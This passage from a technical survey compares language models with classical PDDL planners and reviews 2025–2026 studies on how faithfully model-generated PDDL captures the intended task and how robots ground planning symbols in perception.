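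Short files can describe enormous state spaces. A task with *n* true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, and even its shortest plan can visit nearly all of them. For example, a task might start with a counter of 30 binary digits, all 0, and have the goal of setting them all to 1. Each digit has one action, which sets that digit to 1 and all lower digits to 0, and which is possible only when that digit is 0 and all lower digits are 1. Exactly one action is then possible in every state until the counter is full. The thirty actions fit on two pages, but the only plan has 1,073,741,823 steps, and even a validator would have to work through all of them.

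Such tasks are rare in practice, but planners still often run out of time or memory. Stopping for this reason does not establish whether a plan exists. When Debnath and colleagues labelled tasks by the length of their shortest plan, breadth-first search solved 126 of their 200 block-stacking tasks within its limits. They left the others unlabelled instead of calling them unsolvable or hard.

### What the classical assumptions leave out

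The proofs above also assume that every action has one certain outcome. If the gripper dropped the box in one attempt out of ten, the four-step plan would fail one time in ten, and validating the plan would not reveal this. The planner would have to look for a plan that succeeds with high probability, or for a policy that chooses each action based on what has happened so far.

These guarantees also require a known initial state. If the robot doesn't know whether the door is open, a plan that begins with `open-door` is invalid when the door is already open, because the action requires a closed door, and a plan that skips it is invalid when the door is closed. A correct solution has to check the door and then branch. A planner that handles this uncertainty searches over sets of states the robot might be in, and eight states already form 255 non-empty sets. If the files contain numbers that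 can grow without limit, such as a fuel level, the state space can be infinite, and an exhaustive search may never end.

### Language models and planners on the same files

Most classical guarantees apply to searches that run to the end, so a language model that solves more tasks within a fixed time could still be more useful. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested this in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that no model could have seen them in training. Some were large, with up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

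Besides the PDDL files, each language model received two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners were LAMA (a common baseline) and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names in the files. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes any hint a word like "truck" gives a language model.

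| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, names scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches, with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
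| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

Language models improved quickly. On the same tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small, however, and comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, all three planners did better than either language model. Taking the best planner's result in each domain gives a total of 253 tasks, so running all three planners on every task would have solved more than Gemini did.

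With scrambled names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks, while Gemini solved only 14 fewer. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. But it also solved only seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never identified. Debnath and colleagues saw a larger effect in block stacking, where renaming all the predicates reduced the share of a language model's plans that were valid from 67.5% to 40%. Models seem to vary a lot in how much they depend on familiar words.

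Later results favour language models even more, but on narrower tests. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects. Fast Downward solved 13 and 7, and another planner, OPTIC, solved 22 and 31. *SafeGen-LLM* used a five-minute time limit and tasks chosen to be hard for classical planners, so its results are weak evidence about typical tasks.

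### What a validator adds to a language model's plan

A plan from Gemini that VAL accepts is as trustworthy as one from Scorpion Maidu for the same PDDL, because VAL's answer doesn't depend on where the plan came from. The check also catches the mistakes that language models make. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, plain-language descriptions of planning tasks and checked the answers against hidden PDDL files. Of the plans that failed, 89% contained an impossible action. A system that checks plans before acting would reject these plans before they could cause an accident.

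When VAL rejects a plan, however, the user learns only that this plan is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, and VAL can't show whether another attempt would help. If a task has no plan, a user who keeps asking for one will never find that out. In principle, a complete method could use a validator to check every sequence of actions in turn. In the two-room task, a plan that never returns to a state has at most seven steps, so this method might have to check up to 960,799 sequences. Forward search can determine whether a plan exists after examining eight states, because it records the states it has reached and doesn't explore them again.

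Language models have also been poor at recognising unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten of their 50 tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. The models correctly identified a task as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 were on a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. They almost never called a solvable task impossible. Newer models that reason at length do better. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which used pictures of mazes instead of PDDL, GPT-5.4 reported a path in 25 of 28 mazes that had none, but in only 6 when it reasoned first.

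Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of question about planning tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as whether an action is possible, but hardly improved answers about which states the robot can ever reach. Recognizing that a task is unsolvable requires judging which states are reachable. Frontier models may have moved past this limit, but a model's confident claim that no plan exists is still not a guarantee without a certificate.

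Optimality has the same gap. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on tasks that required digging blocks out of towers and stacking them. A* with a strong admissible heuristic solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit, and LAMA struggled beyond about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100. Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks and only 21% optimally, although the paper describes its precision as near-perfect. When each tower held two goal blocks whose order mattered, it solved 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than optimal.

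They could tell which plans were optimal only because they had designed the tasks so that the lowest cost was two actions for each block in the way plus two for each goal block after the first. A user with an ordinary task has no such formula. The certificates of Dold and colleagues could establish optimality without one, because their checker takes the cost of a validated plan from VAL and needs a separate proof that no plan has a lower cost. The plan could come from a language model, but the proof would still need a systematic search or an invariant found another way.

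A language model can also work inside a search whose guarantees don't depend on it. At ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp argued that using a frontier model as the planner is rarely the best choice, and that having it write parts of a planner is cheaper and can preserve optimality. Corrêa's *leaderboard* lists heuristics that language models wrote for a simple forward search. With the best set, written by GPT-5, the search solved 450 of 720 tasks. The search stays sound and complete however bad the heuristic is, as long as it doesn't use the heuristic to discard states. It doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, because it always expands the state with the lowest estimate and ignores the cost of reaching that state.

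Other systems replace search with a program, written by the language model, that produces plans for a whole domain. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) generates programs that are provably sound for the given PDDL without an outside validator. These programs solved more competition problems than classical planners did under the same limits. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to improve such programs over many rounds, with a validator checking every plan. The resulting programs scored 0.91 for plan quality across eight domains, compared with 0.93 for the best classical planners. Neither kind of program can prove that a task has no plan. If one fails on a new problem, the user still needs a planner that searches.

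## How often does the generated PDDL describe the intended task?

Suppose the language model writes the two-room domain but forgets that the robot needs an empty gripper to open the door:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (door-closed)
  :effect (and (door-open) (not (door-closed))))
```

The optimistic learner in the first section made the same error. The files still parse, and the planner may return the correct plan or the equally short one that starts with `pick-up box1 a`, depending on the order in which it tries actions. VAL accepts either plan, but the second leaves the real robot stuck at the door.

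Generated PDDL can pass or fail at four levels:

1. The files parse.
2. The task is solvable, so a planner finds a plan.
3. The plan is valid in the generated model.
4. The plan works in the intended task.

A parser, a planner and VAL read only the generated files, so they can't check whether a plan works in the intended task. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid for those files, so a solvable generated task nearly always gives a plan that VAL accepts. Most of the failures these tools miss are valid plans that don't work in the intended task.

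PDDL files are *faithful* if they describe the task the user meant. This is a stricter requirement than any of the four levels, because the faulty files above would reach the top level if the planner happened to return the correct plan. A test that runs one plan per task can therefore overstate how often the PDDL is faithful.

### How often the plans work

In August 2026, Laule and colleagues measured how often plans from generated PDDL succeed. Their benchmark pairs each description with a simulator that runs the true rules. They tested PDDLCoder on 106 problems from four held-out domains: the Tower of Hanoi, lifts, satellites, and Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The plans had between 2 and 557 steps.

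A generated domain may define its actions differently from the simulator. For example, its "move" may take both the old and the new position, while the simulator's takes only the new one. Another call to the language model therefore translates each plan into the simulator's actions. When Laule and colleagues translated plans made from the true PDDL files, 98.1% of the plans worked, so translation errors explain few of the failures below. Every row uses the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

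| System | Files don't parse | No plan found | Plan fails in the task | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| Method of Yu and colleagues, adapted | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Direct planning with step-by-step reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |
| Direct planning with self-correction | – | – | 32 | 74 (69.8%) |

NL2Plan failed on most problems before any planner ran, often because an action used an undefined predicate. Of the 67 plans it did produce, 19 (28%) failed in the simulator, compared with 9 of 104 (9%) for PDDLCoder. A sound planner produced all of these plans, so they were valid under the generated PDDL.

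Direct planning beat both older PDDL systems. But with step-by-step reasoning alone, it solved no problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. Laule and colleagues ran each system once per problem, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

PDDLCoder's results depend heavily on the language model:

| Model in PDDLCoder | Files don't parse | No plan found | Plan fails in the task | Plan works | Failures among plans found |
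|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 | 82% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 | 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Weaker models produce fewer files that parse, and the resulting plans are also less likely to work. PDDLCoder's advantage over older systems also varies by model. With Gemma, it solved 65 problems and NL2Plan solved 61. Laule and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

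To find out which parts of PDDLCoder matter, they removed or changed one part at a time and ran it again with DeepSeek:

| Version | Files don't parse | No plan found | Plan fails in the task | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Critic reads the untranslated plan | 7 | 1 | 11 | 87 |
| No plan critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| No feedback, only tools for editing files | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
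| Same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |

The plan critic is a separate call to the language model that receives the user's description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that would be impossible in reality. Without it, the number of failing plans tripled, mostly because the share of working plans on Ring and Peg fell from 93% to 40%. On the Tower of Hanoi, the system did slightly better without the critic.

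Laule and colleagues published a Ring and Peg run with the same kind of error as the faulty `open-door`. The model's first `pick` action required the robot to be at the peg, the ring to be on that peg and the hand to be empty, but it didn't require the ring to be on top. The files parsed, and Fast Downward returned a plan that put the yellow ring on the yellow peg and then took the green ring out from underneath it. The critic flagged this because the robot can reach only the top ring.

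The model repaired the domain by allowing only one ring on each peg. The new plan worked in the simulator, so the run counted as a success. But the description contains no rule against stacking, and the repaired domain would fail on other problems. If every peg held a ring, the robot could only put each ring back where it came from under that domain, so a planner would report that no plan exists. In reality, the robot could finish the task by temporarily stacking one ring on another. Laule and colleagues do not claim that their generated files are equivalent to the true ones.

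### How often a problem file matches a reference

Another way to measure faithfulness is to compare the generated files with files that an expert wrote. A text comparison would reject some correct files, because two files can use different names or state the same goal differently. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that accepts a generated problem file if and only if it describes the same task as the expert's file.

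The test turns each file into a graph whose nodes are the file's objects and facts. Edges connect each fact to its objects and are labelled with each object's position in the fact. The test then adds to each goal every fact that is true in all reachable goal states. Two files are equivalent if some one-to-one pairing of their objects makes the two graphs identical.

The goal in the two-room task is `(box-at box1 b)`. The door is open and the gripper is empty in both reachable goal states, so a file that adds `(door-open)` and `(gripper-empty)` to the goal still describes the same task. A file that adds `(robot-at b)` describes a different task, because the original goal lets the robot end in room A.

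Zuo and colleagues prove that their test returns "true" exactly when the two files are equivalent. The test assumes that both files use the same domain file, so it could never find the missing gripper condition. Completing the goal is also as hard as planning in general, because the test must show that each fact it adds holds in every reachable goal state. Zuo and colleagues wrote fast special-purpose code to do this for three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls with grippers, and painting floor tiles.

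In one experiment, models wrote a problem file from a domain file and a description. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Many errors came from models declaring object types when the domain file used none.

These figures are out of date for the strongest models, which now write problem files for these three well-known domains with few errors. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test on samples of 60 problems, allowing up to two repairs. GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference on 26.7% of them, close to GPT-4o's old result, while GPT-5.5 matched it on 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 on all of them. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 had the same score and Opus reached 96.7%.

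### Accepted files that differ from the reference

Rosa and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a system can judge its own files when there is no reference to compare them with. Their pipeline accepts a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain file, gives a plan that VAL accepts, and matches the description according to a language model acting as critic. When a file fails, the generating model receives the error reports and tries again. In every run, VAL accepted every plan the planners found, so it never caught an error that the planner had missed.

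After each run, they compared the final files with reference files. They could test equivalence for the three Planetarium domains. For the other domains, they tested only whether the two files had the same objects, initial facts, goal facts and quantity to optimise, ignoring differences in names. The table gives results with one worked example in the prompt. "Other classical domains" are depots, logistics and satellites from the benchmark AutoPlanBench. PDDL 2.1 is a later version of the language that adds numbers, such as fuel levels, and actions with durations.

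| Problems | Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | accepted | 58.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Planetarium | equivalent to reference | 41.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Planetarium | same structure as reference | 41.7% | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| Other classical domains | accepted | 48.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Other classical domains | same structure as reference | 65.0% | 98.3% | 66.7% |
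| PDDL 2.1 | accepted | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| PDDL 2.1 | same structure as reference | 6.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

On Planetarium, the pipeline accepted 35 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files, but 12 of them didn't match the reference. On PDDL 2.1 it accepted 44, and 40 of them didn't match. With the newer models, the accepted Planetarium files matched the reference. On PDDL 2.1, the pipeline accepted nearly all of the newer models' files, but few matched.

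Rosa and colleagues warn that a file can differ from the reference without being wrong, and their results support this. When Opus 4.7 had no example in its prompt, 14 of its 60 Planetarium files differed in structure from the reference, but all 60 were equivalent to it. No equivalence test was available for PDDL 2.1, so the low matching rates there don't show how many files were wrong.

Some of the PDDL 2.1 differences are real errors, though. In one description, a planetary rover had to sample some soil, send the data to its lander, and "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1-mini set the counter to zero and wrote the correct goal, but left out the instruction to minimise the counter. The pipeline accepted the file, but a planner using it could return a plan with needless recharging.

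A critic that compares a file with the description should catch such omissions. Rosa and colleagues checked this by judging 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs themselves, chosen to cover both kinds of PDDL.

| | Faithful, according to people | Unfaithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them in 13 of 24 cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. It rejected one correct file because a crate was both "clear" and on top of another crate, although "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate. Wrong rejections can introduce errors, because the generating model then changes a correct file. In the other classical domains, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell after repair from 71.7% to 65.0% with an example, and from 66.7% to 56.7% without one.

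The audit covered only GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger critic may do better. The critic in PDDLCoder clearly helped, but it used a different model and had an easier task. It checked plans, which are short lists of concrete steps, and an impossible step is easier to notice than a condition missing from a PDDL file.

### When the model writes only the goal, or the whole domain

A model has fewer chances to make mistakes when it writes less of the PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) studies a video-game testing setup in which an expert has already written the domain file, the game supplies the initial state, and the model translates only the tester's goal. The researchers' colleagues wrote 90 goals in ordinary language, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 translated between 92%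 and 96% of the goals correctly. When an answer differed from the reference, a PDDL expert judged whether it was right.

Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the given domain file, and the correct response was to say so. Two to four of each model's errors were PDDL goals written for these requests. Such errors are hard to notice because a planner can solve the substitute goal and VAL will accept the plan.

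Domain files are harder. In February 2025, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested 16 models on 101 domains. The descriptions listed every predicate and action with an explanation, but left the models to work out the preconditions and effects. Hu and colleagues scored each part of the file by its F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the generated conditions are in the reference, and how many of the reference's conditions the model generated. If *p* and *r* are these shares, then

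F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The faulty `open-door` has one precondition, which is correct, so *p* = 1. It needs two, so *r* = ½ and its F1 score is ⅔.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6% on preconditions and 58.8% on effects. Three rounds of correcting syntax errors raised these scores to 65.0% and 67.3%. Files that didn't parse earned no credit, which explains part of the shortfall. Newer models would probably score higher.

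Hu and colleagues also read the 101 domain files that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written with two examples in its prompt, and judged 24 correct. Twelve had syntax errors, and 65 parsed but differed in content from the description or the reference. Wrong or missing preconditions made up 30% of these differences, and wrong or missing effects 29%. About 10% were variations that didn't change the meaning.

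An F1 score measures how much of a file is right, not whether its plans work. If a domain has 20 preconditions and the model leaves out only the gripper condition, *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.95, so the file scores 97%, but the robot may still get stuck at the door.

### Which checks can catch an unfaithful model

The two-room task is small enough to work out which checks would catch which errors. The table covers four errors and assumes that the planner returns a shortest plan. The known plan is the correct four-step one. The landmarks are the actions that every plan for the true task must contain, which here are all four actions of the correct plan.

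| Error in the generated files | Planner finds no plan | Known plan is invalid | Plan lacks a landmark | Plan fails when the robot carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `open-door` doesn't require an empty gripper | no | no | no | only if the planner returns the wrong one of two plans |
| `move` doesn't require an open door | no | no | yes | yes |
| `pick-up` requires a closed door | yes | yes | no plan to check | no plan to carry out |
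| The goal is `door-open` | no | no | yes | only if someone checks where the box is |

Testing the generated PDDL on a plan known to work can reveal rules that are too strict, but not missing preconditions. Suppose the generated actions are correct except that some preconditions are missing. Any plan that is valid in the true domain then passes through the same states in the generated one, and every remaining precondition is met. So the plan remains valid, and no number of successful plans will reveal the error.

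*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) therefore checks plans in both directions. It finds up to 100 plans for a problem in the true domain and up to 100 in the generated one, and has VAL run each set in the other domain. The score is

½ × (share of the true domain's plans that are valid in the generated domain + share of the generated domain's plans that are valid in the true domain)

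If we use only the shortest plans, the faulty two-room domain scores ½ × (1/1 + 1/2) = 0.75. The true domain's one shortest plan is also valid in the generated domain, but only one of the generated domain's two shortest plans is valid in the true domain.

The researchers used this score to measure how much symbolic feedback helps a language model repair a generated domain. VAL runs known plans in the generated domain and reports, for example, which action became impossible. Landmarks from the true domain show when a generated plan skips a necessary action. The language model then uses this feedback to rewrite the domain. Over eight domains with 20 runs each, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 54% without feedback to 72% with the best method. Neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

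Most generated domains still fell short of a perfect score. GPT-5-mini produced 17 perfect domains in 160 runs without feedback and at most 35 with it, while the smaller GPT-5-nano produced at most 46. One reason may be that the search for repairs stops as soon as every known plan is valid in the generated domain. The faulty two-room domain already passes that test, so the search would never repair it.

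The plans and landmarks used as feedback in this experiment came from the true domain file, which a user who needs a new domain doesn't have. A user might still write a few plans that should work, to catch overly strict rules, and a few that should fail, to catch missing preconditions. Here, a single failing plan in which the robot opens the door while holding the box would be enough. But anyone who thought of that example could have put the condition in the description.

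Feedback from the planner alone is easier to get but less informative. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, repair stops once the planner finds a plan. Training Llama 3.1 8B on matched descriptions and problem files raised the share of parseable files with a plan from 9.7% to 80.1%, and up to five rounds of repair then raised it only to 80.7%.

Finding a plan after a repair also doesn't show that the repair was right. If the two-room problem file lacks `(connected a b)`, adding that fact makes the task solvable. Changing the initial state so that the box starts in room B also makes it solvable, because the empty plan then solves it.

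People can find errors that all these programs miss. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, reviewers found 56 factual errors in GPT-4's domain files. But reviewers can overlook a missing condition, because `open-door` without the gripper condition looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know this robot. Language models have been weak substitutes for such reviewers. Hu and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on generated domains with people's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Calculating kappa from the audit by Rosa and colleagues gives 0.08.

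### Why no check proves faithfulness to a description

Zuo and colleagues could prove their equivalence test correct because it compares two PDDL files. An English description doesn't define exactly which states and transitions it allows, so no theorem can show directly that a PDDL file matches it. Someone must first turn the description into a formal reference, which leaves the question of whether the reference matches the description.

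Often the task description doesn't determine which PDDL is correct. For example, "The door to room B is closed. Bring the box to room B" doesn't specify whether the robot can open doors with its hands full. The Ring and Peg description specifies that rings go on pegs, but not whether two rings may share one. The correct PDDL then depends on the robot or on what the user intended.

Benchmarks avoid some of this difficulty because their descriptions are unusually complete. Rosa and colleagues note that much of their test data closely follows the structure of the target PDDL file, and that they haven't tested the vaguer language of ordinary users. Success rates on everyday requests are probably lower than the figures above.

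Carrying out plans tests the model against the world instead of against a text. One failure shows that something is wrong, but a success supports only the transitions that the plan used. The faulty two-room model has 14 reachable transitions, so an engineer could have the robot try them all and find the one that fails. Nobody can do that in a task with millions of possible actions, but the robot can still learn from the failures it meets if it can tell from its sensors that the door stayed shut and that its gripper was full at the time.

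## How are the symbols connected to what a robot sees?

A planner starts from a list of true facts, such as `(door-closed)`, so when a robot has only a camera image, some program or person has to decide from the image which facts are true. Researchers call this grounding the predicates, which is different from grounding actions by filling their variables with objects. The robot also needs a motor skill for each action, so that `open-door` leaves the door open.

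Many recent systems connect symbols to what the robot sees with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, so `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?". The answers together make up the initial state. A motor skill may also involve several programs. In *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the skill for picking something up finds the object in the image, proposes grasps, uses a vision-language model to reject those that would hit the table, and then moves the arm.

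The connection can fail in three ways. The robot may misread the initial state, the PDDL may lack a predicate for a difference that matters, or a step in the plan may have no feasible motion.

### A misread initial state

If a state has ten facts and the model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole state is right with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. Almost one plan in five therefore starts from a wrong state. Merler and colleagues found that one task can require up to 120 readings, which would all be right only 9% of the time at 98% accuracy. Real errors often occur together, for example when a dark image spoils several answers, so a fully correct state is somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests.

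One wrong fact can ruin the two-room plan. If the model wrongly answers that the gripper isn't empty, no action is possible in the initial state and the planner reports that no plan exists. If the model reads the closed door as open, the planner returns `pick-up`, `move`, `put-down`, and the robot ends up at a closed door with its gripper full. Merler and colleagues found that facts wrongly read as false led to dead ends, while facts wrongly read as true led the robot to attempt the same impossible action repeatedly.

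One study compared two ways of using vision-language models. In the first, a model read the scene and the classical planner Fast Downward planned from its readings. In the second, the same model chose actions directly. Averaged over five open-weight models, the planner solved 46% of block-stacking tasks and the models alone solved 9%. In a simulated household, the planner solved 5% and the models alone solved 34%. The strongest models read the positions of blocks almost perfectly but were less than 90% accurate on household facts such as "open" and "reachable". Models choosing actions directly could use general knowledge about homes, and one did equally well in the household when it received a blank image.

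Accuracy varies greatly between models. Guo and colleagues collected 61 cases from real robot runs in which a model had to determine whether an action's preconditions or effects held. Gemini 3 Flash was correct on all of them and GPT-5.2 on 58%. On a sorting task with a real arm, the system succeeded in 80% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash and in none with GPT-5.2, which often classified the gripper as empty just after a successful grasp.

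### A difference with no predicate

Suppose the door is sometimes locked, but the PDDL has no predicate for this. The robot tries `open-door` twice, in states where all the listed facts are the same, and succeeds only once. No precondition on those facts can separate the two cases, so the domain needs a new predicate. *SkillWrapper* uses this kind of conflict between a success and a failure to decide when to invent one. A missing precondition such as `gripper-empty` is easier to fix, because the predicate already exists and somebody only has to add it to the rule.

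Its experiments in a simulated kitchen show how much a missing predicate can reduce a planner's success. One planner used the simulator's eight built-in predicates and received their true values, so it had no perception errors. But no predicate recorded whether an object had something on top of it, which matters because the robot can pick up only uncovered objects. The planner solved 79% of the easy tasks, about as many as a planner using an expert's PDDL (81%). On hard tasks it solved 22%, compared with 58% for the planner using the expert's PDDL. It also recognised only 42% of the impossible tasks, while the planner using the expert's PDDL recognised all of them.

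Sometimes no single image shows the missing fact. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) had a simulated robot change an engine's oil, which means unscrewing a cap, pouring in oil and screwing the cap back on. The cap is fastened at both the start and the end, so if the goal is only that the cap is fastened, the empty plan achieves it. The PDDL therefore needs a predicate such as "the cap has been opened once", and the robot needs memory to evaluate it.

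Adding predicates makes the robot more likely to get the state wrong, because it has to read more facts. If it reads each fact with 98% accuracy, the chance that the whole state is right falls from 82% with ten facts to 67% with 20.

### A step with no feasible motion

Symbolic planners usually treat a step as possible whenever its preconditions hold. The robot may still be unable to carry it out, even if it reads every fact correctly. If the box is in a tight corner, the arm may have no way to perform `pick-up box1 a` without hitting the walls. VAL would still accept the plan because the PDDL files don't describe the corner.

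Task and motion planning searches for actions and collision-free movements together. The system in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) first finds a sequence of actions and then looks for movements that carry it out. If it finds none, a vision-language model uses a report of the failure to revise the PDDL problem file, and the system plans again. This helps if the file was wrong, for example because it left out an object in the robot's way, but changing a correct file can only give the system a different task.

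A motion planner that finds no movement also proves less than a classical planner that finishes its search and finds no plan. Many motion planners sample possible movements, so they can miss one that exists. In a block-stacking test by Guo and colleagues, one system's motion planner found no feasible path, but their own system stacked the blocks with the same type of arm.

### Learning the rules by acting

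A robot that notices its failures can use them to correct its PDDL. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, built a system that infers preconditions and effects this way. A person supplies the task in words, the names of the actions, the types of object and the predicates. In a household where the robot sees only part of the scene, the system works as follows:

1. The robot explores and builds a map, and a vision-language model turns the map into a problem file.
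2. A language model proposes a plan. The system simulates the first five steps under its current rules and replaces any step that those rules forbid.
3. The robot carries out the plan until an action fails, which the system recognises because, for example, the scene hasn't changed.
4. The language model judges whether an error in the problem file caused the failure. If so, it corrects the file and the process returns to step 2. Otherwise it writes an explanation, such as "the gripper was full", because the environment gives no error message.
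5. The model uses the explanation to propose preconditions and effects for all the actions. Fast Downward then searches for a plan with these rules. If it finds none, or if its plan fails, the process returns to step 2.

The system stores a probability of including each proposed condition in the next domain file. This probability starts at 1. In each round, the system multiplies it by 0.8, adds 0.2 if the model proposes the condition again, and subtracts 0.14 if the model proposes the opposite. If the model proposes a condition once and never repeats it, the probability falls to 0.51 after three rounds. But the probability stays at 1 for an error that the model keeps repeating, so the method filters out occasional mistakes better than persistent ones.

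Zhu and colleagues tested this on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in a 3D simulator. Their system succeeded on 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet planning directly and 60% for RoboGPT, the best earlier system they tested. When Claude or GPT-4o wrote the domain file in a single attempt, without acting, no task succeeded. Learning in ALFRED took 24 restarts and 158 executed actions. Restarts are easy in a simulator, but a real kitchen is harder to restore after something breaks.

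They also tested the method on a real robot arm in three block-stacking tasks. It recovered every rule after about nine actions per task, even though the arm sometimes put a block in the wrong place. But the robot met only two-thirds of the goal conditions. Since the rules were correct, the failures most likely came from the motor skills.

This learning doesn't improve the goal, because the system writes the goal once and never revises it. The method also depends on a strong language model. When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o throughout with the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, the F1 score of the learned rules fell from 91 to below 30.

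### Learning the rules from one demonstration

Kamale and Berenson's PDDL-ART starts from one successful demonstration instead of trial and error. It takes a recording of the demonstration with images and the exact positions of the gripper and objects, plus a short task description and a list of objects and action names. A vision-language model invents the predicates and writes both PDDL files, which then go through two stages of checks.

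In the first stage, VAL checks the syntax and Fast Downward must find a non-empty plan. The model then compares the initial state with the first image of the demonstration, and the plan with the description. In the second stage, a simulated robot carries out the plan. The system matches each action to the part of the demonstration where the gripper moved most similarly, and the model judges whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both the simulation and the demonstration. The model can call a tool that measures distances, for example to decide whether the gripper holds a nut. It can also look up a fact's last known value with another tool, as it must for the oil cap. The system sends any mismatch back to the model to correct.

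Over six simulated tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%), while a vision-language model that reasoned step by step and planned directly succeeded in 47 (78.3%). Both used GPT-5.5. Eight of the nine extra successes came from two tasks, changing an oil filter and changing the oil. Both methods succeeded every time on the two easiest tasks.

| Version of PDDL-ART with GPT-5.5 | Planner finds a plan | Plan matches the demonstrated task |
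|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| With first-stage checks | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| With both stages | 95.0% | 93.3% |

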